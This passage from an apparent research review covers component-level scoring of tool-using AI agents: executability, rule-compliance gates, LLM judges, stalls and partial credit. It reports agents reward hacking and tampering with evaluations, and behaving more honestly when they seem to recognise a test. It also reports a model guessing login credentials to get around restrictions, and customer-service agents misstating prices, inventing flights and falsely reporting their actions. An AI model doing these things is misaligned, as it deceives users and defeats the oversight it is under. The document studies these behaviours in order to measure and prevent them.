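Two of the four fully executable runs succeeded, so s is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. This is the same 60% success rate as before, but the breakdown also shows that a third of the successes came after an invalid call.

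On these runs, however, the metric penalizes only E, which read the fare rules and finished the task. Runs B, C and D count as perfectly executable because the software accepts an update without a fare check, an eighth identical lookup and a booking for the wrong day. C's stall even gives it the greatest first-error depth of all the runs. Rezaeian and colleagues say that executability doesn't certify that a run was correct or safe.

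Measuring the process can reveal differences that a final-state check misses. In one example, an agent tries to delete a contact by giving a phone number where the tool expects an internal identifier. The software rejects the call, and the agent looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. An agent that looked up the identifier first would reach the same final state without an invalid call. The difference may not matter for a contact list, but it could if the first call had cost money or alerted a human operator.

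### Checking the plan before acting

Rezaeian and colleagues used these metrics to compare four ways of running an agent. The first alternates between reasoning and acting. The second writes a plan but doesn't have to follow it, and the third uses its plan as an explicit guide. The fourth also follows a plan, but a language model first checks the plan for missing tools, bad arguments and unmet conditions, and the planner can revise it up to four times.

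They ran all four with three models on 564 tasks, for 6,768 runs in all. The tasks were 200 from BFCL's multi-turn set, 200 from ToolSandbox, and all 164 airline and retail tasks in τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The results for GPT-5.4 on BFCL were as follows.

| Agent | Success | Fully executable | Normalized area | Recovered after an invalid call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 61% | 69% | 0.83 | 0% of 61 runs |
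| Optional plan | 78% | 78% | 0.85 | 0% of 44 runs |
| Unchecked plan | 94% | 47% | 0.54 | 88% of 106 runs |
| Checked plan | 94% | 94% | 0.96 | 0% of 12 runs |

The last two agents have the same success rate. But the agent with the unchecked plan made an invalid call in more than half of its runs, and about half of its successes came after such a call. Checking the plan first raised the share of fully executable runs from 47% to 94%. The gap was even wider with Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. With an unchecked plan, only 10 of its 200 runs were fully executable. All 10 succeeded, and so did 138 of the other 190, for a success rate of 74%.

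Agents without a binding plan never recovered from an invalid call, while the agent with the unchecked plan nearly always did, which is odd because the model and tools were the same. Perhaps following a plan leads to a different kind of invalid call that is easy to repair, such as using an identifier before looking it up. The high recovery rate is not a reason to prefer the unchecked plan, since the agent with the checked plan rarely made invalid calls.

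The agent with the higher success rate sometimes has fewer fully executable runs. On ToolSandbox with GPT-5.4, the unchecked plan had a success rate of 69% and the checked plan 63%, but only 48% of the unchecked plan's runs were fully executable, compared with 94% of the checked plan's. The difference in success could be due to chance, but the difference in executability is far too large for that. A developer would have to decide how much an invalid call matters in their application.

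On the airline and retail tasks, checking the plan brought no consistent benefit. With GPT-5.4, 93% to 95% of runs were fully executable whichever method the agent used, so there was little to improve. The weaker models had more room to improve, but checking the plan raised the share only from 79% to 81% with GPT-4.1 and lowered it from 60% to 51% with Llama 4 Maverick. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a customer's replies can make a plan out of date, but they haven't tested this. In a separate comparison, a GPT-5.4 checker with the full allowance of plans changed the share by only 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error, and added about 41,000 tokens and almost three minutes to the average task.

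With GPT-5.4 and an unchecked plan, the agent failed about 80 of these 164 tasks, and in roughly 70 of those failures every call was executable. Most failures in this kind of customer service are therefore more like run D's wrong date than run E's rejected update, and a developer would need component scores other than call validity to diagnose them.

Rezaeian and colleagues did not train an agent on executability in this experiment, but they list optimizing against these signals as future work. The normalized area would be easy to inflate. If run E had begun with four harmless calls to `get_fare_rules`, its rejected update would have been the fifth of eight calls, and its score would have risen from 0 to 0.5. Training does not reward this padding as long as the score is only a metric.

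## Whether component scores expose shortcuts behind successful runs

Run B moved the booking without checking the fare, and it still counts toward the 60% success rate. Developers lose little by scoring only the outcome if agents seldom succeed this way, but if it happens often, the success rate makes an agent look safer than it is. Researchers have counted such cases in customer service, where agents break rules or mislead customers, and in computer work, where agents find ways around the task.

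### Comparing what the agent saw, said and did

The customer-service figures come from Cao and colleagues' method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They separately log the agent's reads (lookups), writes (data changes) and messages to the customer. An LLM judge then checks whether these agree with each other, with the rules and with the tool outputs. Each of four checks gives 0 if the judge finds any violation in the run, and 1 otherwise.

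| Check | What the judge compares | When run B would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rules followed | Actions with the rules | If the rules require a fare check |
| Rules stated correctly | Messages with the rules | If the agent misstates a rule |
| Claimed actions made | Messages with the calls | If the agent says it checked the fare |
| Data reported correctly | Messages with the tool outputs | If the agent describes fare conditions it never looked up |

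If B tells the customer only that the new flight is booked, the first check is the only one it can fail. It can fail that check only if the airline has written the requirement down, because the method can't detect violations of unwritten norms.

The example from Cao and colleagues is also a flight change. The booking cost $200, and a change made more than 24 hours after booking costs $50. Comparing final states would miss an agent that misreports data by quoting the fare as $150, or one that misreports its own action by saying the change was free after the software deducted $50.

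A success counts only if the run passes all four checks and two more, on whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every direct question:

gated success = success × the six check results

Suppose the rules for the five airline runs require a fare check and all the agent's messages are accurate. Runs A and E still count as successes but B does not, so the success rate falls from 60% to 40%. Pass^2, which measures consistency, falls by a larger proportion, from 3/10 to 1/10. If the rules also required the agent to look up a booking before trying to change it, a strict judge would fail E too, even though the software had already blocked its mistake.

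### Between a quarter and three quarters of successes

Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Agent and domain | Success | Gated success | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
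| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

About 27% of GPT-5's successes failed at least one check, as did up to 78% of Mistral's. On retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi by 7 points before the gate but trailed it by 11 points afterward. A developer choosing between them on the ungated success rate would therefore have picked the agent with far more hidden violations.

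GPT-5's failures look more like inconsistency than inability. It had at least one clean success in four runs on 87% of retail tasks, but four clean successes on only 24%.

Most of these failures are not shortcuts like B's. The researchers read the 131 successful airline runs that the judge had failed and found rule-breaking actions in 50. Those actions included skipped checks, but also improper offers of compensation and needless transfers to human staff. False statements were more common. Kimi's most frequent fault was misstating the rules, and Mistral's was misreporting data, including wrong refund totals and invented flights.

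Some of the false statements would have caused the customer to lose money or time. Mistral charged one customer $209 for an upgrade after the customer had agreed to pay $69. In another run, Kimi changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m. Other violations were much milder, such as leaving out an exception when explaining a rule. The gate treats all violations alike, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The gated success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often customers are harmed.

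### How far to trust the judge

With six checks, even a fairly accurate judge could fail many good runs. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the judge would fail about 26% of flawless successes (1 − 0.95⁶). That is almost exactly GPT-5's figure, so the result depends on how often the judge is wrong.

The researchers read the 131 airline runs flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 124, which suggests that false alarms were much rarer. Removing the false alarms lowers GPT-5's share of corrupt airline successes only from 27% to 25%. The researchers also checked 150 randomly chosen judgments from the whole experiment and agreed with 134, or 89%. For violations involving unnecessary or forbidden calls, a program that looked for calls missing from the answer key confirmed about 90% of the judge's findings. This is weaker evidence because the judge had also seen the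 answer key.

GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and a judge that favored itself might invent violations by the other agents or overlook its own. The researchers found little sign of invented violations. For each of the three agents, they confirmed 94% to 95% of the judge's verdicts against successful airline runs. But they read only the successful runs that the judge had failed, so they could not tell how many violations it had overlooked, or whether it had overlooked more of GPT-5's. Anthropic reports such favoritism in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. Mythos 5.1 graded runs slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Self-favoritism is less likely to affect the change in ranking between Mistral and Kimi, since GPT-5 was judging two other companies' models.

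The reading also revealed faults in τ-bench. In one run, a simulated customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket, which the rules did not allow. GPT-5 refused, then offered a new booking, which the rules did allow. The customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. The judge failed the run partly because the promised booking was missing. But if GPT-5 had made the booking, τ-bench would have failed it for changing the database. Cao and colleagues think this may have been the best customer service in the set, although GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer the customer after being told not to.

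The same fault can also hide an agent's mistake. Mistral quoted $1,197 for an itinerary that would have cost three passengers $3,591. The customer accepted, the conversation ended, and the untouched database matched the target. With one more turn, the agent might have made the change and failed the ordinary test. A developer could fix cases like this by repairing the simulated customer, without scoring the process. The counts also suggest that the researchers used all 50 airline tasks, including the 24 that Princeton's corrected version leaves out. The 27% to 78% range is strong evidence that success rates hide many violations on this benchmark, but the exact percentages probably wouldn't hold on a cleaner one.

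Developers can avoid the judge by requiring particular calls. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that watch short first-person videos and help with tasks such as shopping and cooking. A run succeeds only if it contains the annotated calls and leaves the database in the right state, and a program can check both. The best of eight models succeeded on 34.95% of tasks. An airline test built this way would fail run B because it lacks the `get_fare_rules` call.

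This kind of test fails agents that take other valid routes, can't verify whether the agent told the customer the truth, and requires a lot of annotation. Two people annotated each of EgoBench's 1,590 tasks, at about 2.2 tasks per hour each, for a total of roughly 1,400 hours of work.

### Scoring correctness and integrity separately

A gate combines the result and the way the agent reached it into one number. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, reports the two separately. Agents in the benchmark use a command line, Python and a set of files for jobs such as cleaning data, investigating logs and speeding up programs. A program outside the agent's reach tests the result on hidden data. Fixed rules then flag shortcuts in the log of commands and file accesses, so the integrity score does not need an LLM judge. Run B would score 1 for correctness and 0 for integrity if the rules covered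 skipped fare checks.

The rules look for six kinds of shortcut:

- using answers or hints that the agent was not meant to have
- tampering with the evaluation
- skipping or faking required steps
- exploiting weaknesses in how the scoring program reads the output
- tailoring the work to the visible tests
- disrupting the evaluation to avoid a bad score

The exploit rate is the share of runs with at least one attempted shortcut, successful or not. The table gives results for six of the 13 models. The harder tasks allow the same shortcuts but take more work to complete without them.

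| Model | Success | Exploit rate | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 have almost the same success rate, but o3 exploited the environment in more than a tenth of its runs and Opus in none.

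These percentages are much lower than Cao and colleagues', but Thaman counts only attempts to get around the task, not every false statement. The exploit rate also includes failed runs, and an agent that invents a result will often fail the hidden test. Even if all of R1-Zero's exploits had ended in success, they would account for only about 17% of its successes.

The two DeepSeek models share a base model, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example responses and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning from the start. R1-Zero's rate was more than 20 times as high, with similar gaps in all four groups of tasks. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, although the two training processes also differed in other ways. At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models with more emphasis on reasoning also had higher rates than the same company's other models, but those models differ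 in even more ways.

Exploit rates rose for every model on the harder tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 calls instead of 12. Two Claude models had a rate of zero on standard tasks, and their increases were too small to be convincing individually. Even so, a clean record on easy tasks doesn't guarantee one on hard tasks. Reading the agent's reasoning would not reliably reveal exploits, since 28% of those by models with visible reasoning came without any stated justification.

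To test the rules, Thaman read 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. The flags were right in 47 cases. In the other three, the agent had listed the contents of a folder but had not used what it found. None of the 50 unflagged runs contained a shortcut, but a sample of 50 would contain none about one time in 20 even if the rules had missed shortcuts in 5.8% of unflagged runs. The average exploit rate across the 13 models was only 4.6%, so the rules could have missed as many shortcuts as they found.

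The reported percentages are also hard to reconcile with the sample sizes. Each model attempted ten versions of each group of tasks, with six steps per version. That gives 60 results per group, so a single exploit would produce a rate of 1.7%, but DeepSeek-V3's rates for the four groups range from 0.4% to 0.8%. Thaman may have counted more runs than the description suggests or adjusted the figures. The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is large enough to be meaningful despite this uncertainty, but the differences among the models with low exploit rates are not.

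### Shortcut rates in newer models

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. More recent figures show that shortcuts remain common in some tests, but companies and outside testers measure them so differently that the rates are hard to compare.

One way to detect shortcuts is to give an agent an impossible task, since any apparent success must come from a shortcut. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that the model had a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems. An instruction not to cheat lowered it to 20%. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the rate was 13.3% without the instruction and 3.8% with it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more often, and its rate on the graphical tasks was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). These tests measure what an agent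 does when honest work can't succeed, so they don't show how many successes on ordinary tasks come from shortcuts.

By September, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. It was also less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, and less likely than Claude Opus 5 to use leaked answers without telling the user. But when the same system card tested tasks that begin at a login screen, Mythos 5.1 and the other Claude models tried to guess the credentials in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also made more serious attempts to get around the restrictions. Anthropic traced the behavior to faulty training tasks that had rewarded it. A low average rate of cheating can therefore hide a shortcut that an agent takes almost every time it can.

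Outside testers have found higher cheating rates than Anthropic's summary might suggest. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a quick test of Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one task, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behavior cut its rate from 34% to 7%, while the same sentence barely changed Fable 5.1's rate. If that result holds up, a model that recognizes a test may look more honest during the test than it would be in real use.

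At first, the grader's flags looked like mistakes to peralice, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions seemed fine. But the numbers in the code differed from the ones in those descriptions, in ways that mattered. Anyone who checks a sample of runs by reading only the agent's final message could make the same error. Comparing the message with the actions, as Cao and colleagues' judge does, would have revealed the mismatch.

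METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to a set level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for this OpenAI model ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated runs with cheating. METR did not consider either figure reliable. In this case, the success rate is meaningful only if honest successes are separated from the rest.

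Rates in everyday use are far lower than in these tests. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6*, acknowledges that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites the card as finding that the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about one in 400 real tasks from OpenAI employees. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored internally. The two companies' figures are not comparable because a long task can contain many responses. Both also depend on what the monitoring could detect.

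### Closing the loopholes

Developers who score only the outcome can argue that removing shortcuts stops agents from using them. Thaman tested this by restricting which files the agents could read, protecting the files used for scoring, tightening the checks on outputs, verifying each step and randomizing some intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. (The starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average for the 13 models, probably because it includes other tasks.) The success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents could evidently do the work without the shortcuts.

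This is good evidence for repairing the environment first. But the success rate stayed the same, so Thaman needed the integrity score to show that the loopholes mattered and that the repairs had worked. Verifying each step also checks the process, even if the agent never receives a separate reward for it.

The airline could remove B's shortcut by having the software reject any update until the agent has called `get_fare_rules`. B's second call would then fail, and the agent would have to make the missing call before finishing. An agent that called `get_fare_rules` but ignored the output would still fail tasks in which the fare forbids the change. For this fault, an outcome test and a stricter tool could provide most of the benefit of a component score.

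The same repairs would not stop an agent from misleading a customer. In one of Cao and colleagues' runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, saw a regular membership, then transferred the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as Gold. The run passed because the database was correct throughout and the agent had made the required lookup.

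A program could catch some false statements by comparing the $69 that Mistral quoted with the $209 it charged, or the 5 p.m. departure with the time in the tool output. τ-bench checks messages only for information that the task's author listed, and the task with the $69 quote listed none. Claims about the rules are harder to check because an agent can word them in many ways. For example, Kimi told one customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that does not exist. Detecting that requires a person or an LLM judge to check the conversation against the rules.

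## Whether component scores locate stalls and partial failures

Runs C and D both get an outcome reward of 0, but they need different fixes because the agent in run C repeats a lookup and the agent in run D gets a date wrong. A developer can often use component scores to find where such a run went wrong, if one of the components measures the relevant behavior. Finding out why it went wrong usually also takes an experiment.

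### Signs of a stall

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail. One of those papers lists repeated calls among seven common tool errors. Others describe agents on long tasks that reread files, repeat calls that have already failed and get stuck in loops. A developer can look for stalls in four ways:

- count repeated calls
- count calls beyond the number a person needed
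- record whether the agent used up its budget of calls
- record whether it gave up before then

Run C repeats a call seven times, makes five more calls than the three required, and uses up its budget of eight. The repeated calls are the most informative measure because they show that the stall began at the second call. First-error depth does not detect the stall because the software accepted every lookup.

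In run E, the rejected update and the final update may be identical calls, but the second attempt was sensible because the agent had looked up the booking in between. If the program counts a repeat only when the same call returns the same output, it excludes E's second attempt and still counts the repeats in run C.

### Calls and turns beyond a human reference

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, measured wasted effort on 58 ride-hailing tasks in Chinese. The agent talks to a simulated customer and has 26 tools for jobs such as finding addresses and booking rides. To set a reference, people did each task themselves with the same simulated customer. The researchers took the median number of tool calls and the median number of turns, meaning messages to the customer, and counted anything above these as excess. A run's score is

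efficiency = success × 0.88^(excess calls) × 0.78^(excess turns)

A panel of three language models scores success as 0 or 1. The other two numbers come from human preferences. Annotators compared two successful runs of the same task and chose the more efficient one, and the researchers used those choices to fit a penalty for each extra call and each extra turn. The penalty for an extra turn was about twice that for an extra call.

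In one successful run, the agent made 18 excess calls while booking a ride to a McDonald's. It searched for five wrong locations before using the destination it already had. The run's efficiency is about 0.11. In another successful run, the customer twice told the agent to handle the booking, but the agent asked for the same address three times. That run had seven excess turns and one excess call, and its efficiency is about 0.16. The success rate counts both runs as full successes.

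MiMo had the highest success rate of the 24 models, 87.4%, but ranked tenth for efficiency. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 82% of the time and ranked fourteenth. Han and colleagues attribute both low rankings mainly to extra tool calls, but the tool-call part of the score deserves the least trust. On new tasks, the score matched annotators' preferences on 90.6% of pairs that differed in turns. It matched them on 50% of pairs that differed only in tool calls, which is no better than chance. In those pairs, annotators preferred the run with more calls as often as the run with fewer.

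Two of the annotators agreed with each other on 78% of such pairs, so the annotators were not guessing. They could read what the calls were for. An agent that checks the travel time to several pickup points makes more calls than one that picks a point blindly, and the customer may be better off, but a call count can't distinguish those extra calls from a search for the wrong McDonald's.

The formula also misses problems in the five airline runs. Assuming no excess turns, run A scores 1 and run E scores 0.88. Run B also scores 1, because skipping the fare check kept it under the reference. Runs C and D both score 0 because they failed. The score therefore shows waste in successful runs, but a developer looking for run C's stall would need the excess counts before they are multiplied by success.

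### Running out of budget or giving up

In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) recorded how agents stall when they don't know what their tools do. They gave 28 tools random codes for names, so the agent has to learn what each one does by trying it. An episode has five consecutive tasks of up to 100 actions each. In the hardest version, a quarter of the codes switch tools between tasks, valid calls time out at random, and some tasks have a short time limit.

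The table shows how five of the 15 models failed, averaged over all versions with random codes, and how they did on the hardest version.

| Model | Failures: budget used up | Failures: gave up | Hardest version: episodes completed | Hardest version: tasks solved, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% | 25% | 4.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 37.5% | 20% | 2.35 |
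| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.3% | 50.7% | 0% | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.15 |

This helps in choosing a fix. GPT-5.4 always quit before the budget ran out, so a larger budget would not help it, and Gemini 3.5 Flash would not benefit from encouragement to keep trying.

To see whether the long searches were necessary, Toh and colleagues worked out a strategy that needs fewer calls. When codes switch, seven of them rotate in a cycle. Each tool's output remains recognizable, so an agent that gets the wrong tool can try that tool's old code next, and repeat this until it finds the right one. With a complete and current map of the tools, this takes at most six extra calls per switch and 4.25 on average, or about 17 over the four switches in an episode.

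In the episodes they completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 72 more actions with switching codes than without, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 78 more. Some of the extra actions were unavoidable because neither model had tried every tool before the first switch, but the researchers found that the models mostly searched exhaustively instead of following the chain. The reference here is a calculated strategy rather than a person's call count, so it is easier to tell how much of the work the agent could have avoided.

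The benchmark also shows why a developer shouldn't penalize every repeated call. Retrying is the right response to a random timeout. Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately 71.8% of the time, while the much weaker GPT-OSS 20B never did. But Claude Sonnet 5 also kept using codes that had switched to other tools, 5.32 times per task in the hardest version.

### Ways of giving partial credit

The last two columns of the table show that Claude Sonnet 5 solved more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro but completed no whole episodes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed a fifth of them, so which model did better depends on how the developer counts unfinished work.

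Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, compare four ways of counting it. In their benchmark, KNOWS, agents research a topic on the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each of the 110 tasks has several checkpoints, and each checkpoint has several steps that a program or a language model checks. The four scores for a task are:

- whole task: 1 if every step is correct, otherwise 0
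- whole checkpoints: the share of checkpoints in which every step is correct
- checkpoint fraction: the share of correct steps in each checkpoint, averaged over the checkpoints
- step fraction: the share of all steps that are correct

One task asks for a presentation on the history of video games. Its four checkpoints have six steps for the title slide, eight for the content slides, four for the summary slide and four for the images on the content slides. Suppose one agent makes a perfect title slide and summary but no content slides. Suppose a second agent makes the whole deck with one small fault in each checkpoint, such as a missing image credit. The second agent gets 5 of 6, 7 of 8, 3 of 4 and 3 of 4 steps right.

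| Score | Agent with no content slides | Agent with small faults throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 0 | 0 |
| Whole checkpoints | 50% | 0% |
| Checkpoint fraction | 50% | 80% |
| Step fraction | 45% | 82% |

A teacher would surely prefer the second deck, but the whole-checkpoint score favors the first.

The ranking also changes in the published results, though by less. GPT-5.5 without screenshots completed 20.6% of checkpoints, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 with screenshots. Claude had the higher step fraction, 39.1% to 38.0%, but that gap is small enough to be chance. Neither completed a single task, so their success rates are tied at zero.

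One mistake can also cause many checks to fail. Perplexity's Comet, the best agent in the study, failed 124 checks of how its documents were organized. Of these, 84 came from one task in which it did not build the slide structure the user requested. A developer who saw only the total might conclude that Comet has a general problem with structure.

### Finding, calling and acting too soon

Scores for successive stages of a task locate faults better. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had agents trade stocks and cryptocurrencies with pretend money for about 30 days. In one set-up, the agent had to find a suitable tool in a large collection and then call it correctly. Qwen3-Max scored 0.736 for finding tools and 0.978 for making valid calls. Grok-4.20 scored 0.805 and 0.666, so it was better at finding tools but much worse at calling them. A developer might therefore improve the tool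 search for Qwen3-Max and the instructions on tool arguments for Grok-4.20.

Grok-4.20 also earned the highest return in this set-up, despite having the lowest combined tool score. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that you can't tell from returns how well an agent uses its tools. That seems right, since a month of trading involves a lot of luck. But for the same reason, the result can't show that the tool scores measure anything that matters for trading.

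Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, check whether an agent gathers the necessary facts before it changes anything. In their simplest tasks with an action, the agent must look up certain records and then make one change, such as refunding a duplicate charge. A program checks which facts the agent had established before it acted. Its success rate is the product of three shares:

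success = share that acted × share of those that investigated fully first × success after a full investigation

The researchers ran five models, each with two harnesses (software that connects a model to its tools). The GLM-5.2 results show what the breakdown adds.

| Harness | Acted | Investigated fully first | Success after a full investigation | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCode | 99% | 33% | 98% | 32% |
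| Inspect | 63% | 54% | 93% | 31% |

The success rates are almost equal, but with ZCode the agent usually acted too soon, and with Inspect it often didn't act at all. Once it had investigated fully, it nearly always made the right change. The same was true of most other combinations. The agent acted too soon in 37% to 67% of the runs in which it acted. When it investigated fully first, it succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations and 83% of the time in the other.

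On the airline task, these stages would distinguish among the runs that failed or took a shortcut. B acted too soon, C never acted, and D investigated fully but then made the wrong change. E would also count as acting too soon because of its first attempt, even though the software blocked that attempt.

The scores depend on which facts the task's author considered necessary. Lin and colleagues had reviewers read 300 runs and judge whether the evidence supported the action. The reviewers disagreed with the program on only five.

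### From where to why

An agent may act too soon because it never looked for a record, or because it looked, found nothing and carried on. Lin and colleagues removed one decisive record from each of 43 tasks and ran three agents on them. Each agent still acted in 47% to 53% of its runs, for a total of 66 runs. In 65 of those, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record. Some of these calls may have come too late to matter, but a score that only checked for the call would have passed almost all of the 66 runs.

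The researchers then changed what the agents saw. When the person making the request claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted less often, although one might expect reassurance to make them act more. For two of them, the number of runs with an action fell from 23 to 6. Telling the agents that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. These experiments still don't show why the agents behaved this way, but they rule out some obvious explanations and fixes, which the component scores alone could not do.

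### Reading training results

Component scores can also explain why an agent changes during training. BFCL tests separately whether a model calls a tool when a suitable one is available and whether it refrains when none fits. Qian and colleagues' ToolRL results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 show why a developer needs both tests.

| Training | Calls when a tool fits | Refrains when none fits | Overall BFCL score |
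|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 82% | 19.4% |
| Proximal policy optimization | 100% | 18% | 38.3% |
| GRPO | 100% | 56% | 46.2% |
| GRPO, everything must match | 100% | 12% | 36.7% |
| GRPO, bonus for longer reasoning | 94% | 5% | 33.2% |

Proximal policy optimization nearly doubled the overall score, but it also made a model that had rarely called tools call them almost regardless of the request. Always calling a tool is enough to score 100% on the first test. That test also seems to have only 17 or 18 cases, since nearly all the published scores are multiples of one seventeenth or one eighteenth, so a single case can move the result by about six points.

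In some training runs, every score falls at once. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with GRPO on whole multi-step tasks, and its average success on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 3.5% to 0%. They sorted its outputs into proper tool calls, proper text replies, polluted outputs with misplaced control tokens, and collapsed outputs with almost no content. Control tokens are special pieces of text that show where a tool call begins or where the agent's turn ends. As training went on, stray control tokens appeared in ordinary replies. Eventually the model mostly opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn.

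On a separate benchmark, ACEBench, the model's score fell from 31.6% before training to 0% afterward when it had to write calls in the format used in training. In ACEBench's own format, its score fell only from 26% to 24.75%. Training had therefore damaged its use of one format and left the underlying ability almost intact. That ability was modest, though, and the model solved no multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's format before or after training.

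Scores for tool names and arguments would have been misleading here, because a program can't find a tool name in an empty call. Both scores would have dropped to zero, as if the model had lost the ability to use its tools. Diagnosing the failure required a component score for output type and a test in a second format.

Conversely, a version that learned from correct examples before reinforcement learning reached 17.25% on BFCL but scored 0% in ACEBench's format. Hao and colleagues got the best results for this model, 25.75% on BFCL, by alternating reinforcement learning with training on corrected failures and written reflections on the model's runs.

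Other warning signs come from the training process. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent whose training collapsed after the researchers stopped assigning credit to individual turns. Before the collapse, the version of the model that generated the runs and the version being trained assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same text. This divergence grew about a hundredfold, which the researchers call a common precursor of such collapses. A developer who watched only rewards and component scores could miss it.

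### When half-finished work is worse than none

Partial credit assumes that doing more of a task correctly is better, but a half-finished task can be worse than one never started. Suppose an airline agent has to cancel one booking and then make another. If it stops after the cancellation, it might earn half the credit for doing half the work, but the customer has no seat. An agent that did nothing would earn 0, but the customer would still have the original booking.

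Lin and colleagues found that in tasks requiring several changes, 10% to 33% of runs made at least one change and still failed. Some of these runs may have done no harm, because the count includes workflows that failed only for lack of evidence. When Claude Opus 5 worked through a fixed sequence of changes in Claude Code, 27% of its runs ended this way, which is about 69% of its failures. For GLM-5.2 in ZCode, 33% of runs ended this way, but they made up only 38% of its failures because most of its failed runs changed nothing.

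Unfinished work can also be worthless without being harmful. Gill and colleagues considered one of Comet's slide decks unusable, although it earned a checkpoint fraction of 0.54 and a step fraction of 0.59. Comet had completed only 14% of the checkpoints, so this stricter score better reflected the deck's quality, unlike in the example of the two video-game decks.

No single rule for partial credit handles all these cases, because the value of a correct step depends on what the agent does next. Developers can at least report how many failed runs changed something and check whether anyone could undo the change. For the airline, that would distinguish run D from run C.

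## Whether agents learn to game component rewards

Some researchers keep component scores out of the reward mainly because an agent might learn to raise a score without doing the work it is meant to measure. Some rewards provably never change which behavior is best, but component rewards for tool calls are not usually among them. Most of the experimental evidence on gaming concerns how models write their responses, and only a little comes from agents that call tools.

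### Paying for every lookup

Suppose the airline agent earns 1 for a correct final booking and 0.2 for every successful `get_booking` call, because the developer wants it to look before it acts. Run A then earns 1.2. Run C, which looks up the same booking eight times and never changes it, earns 1.6. Runs B and E earn 1.2 and D earns 0.2, so the group's mean is 1.08 and its standard deviation is 0.47. The advantage is +1.11 for C and +0.26 for A, so GRPO reinforces C's repeated lookups about four times as strongly as A's correct run.

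The agent can score higher than C. With a limit of eight calls, the highest-scoring run looks up the booking seven times and then updates it, for a total reward of 2.4. It skips the fare check because reading the fare rules would use up a call that could have earned 0.2.

Without a limit on calls, the agent might get the most reward by never finishing. Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, looking up the booking forever gives a discounted total of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while run A gives 0.2 + 0.9² × 1 = 1.01.

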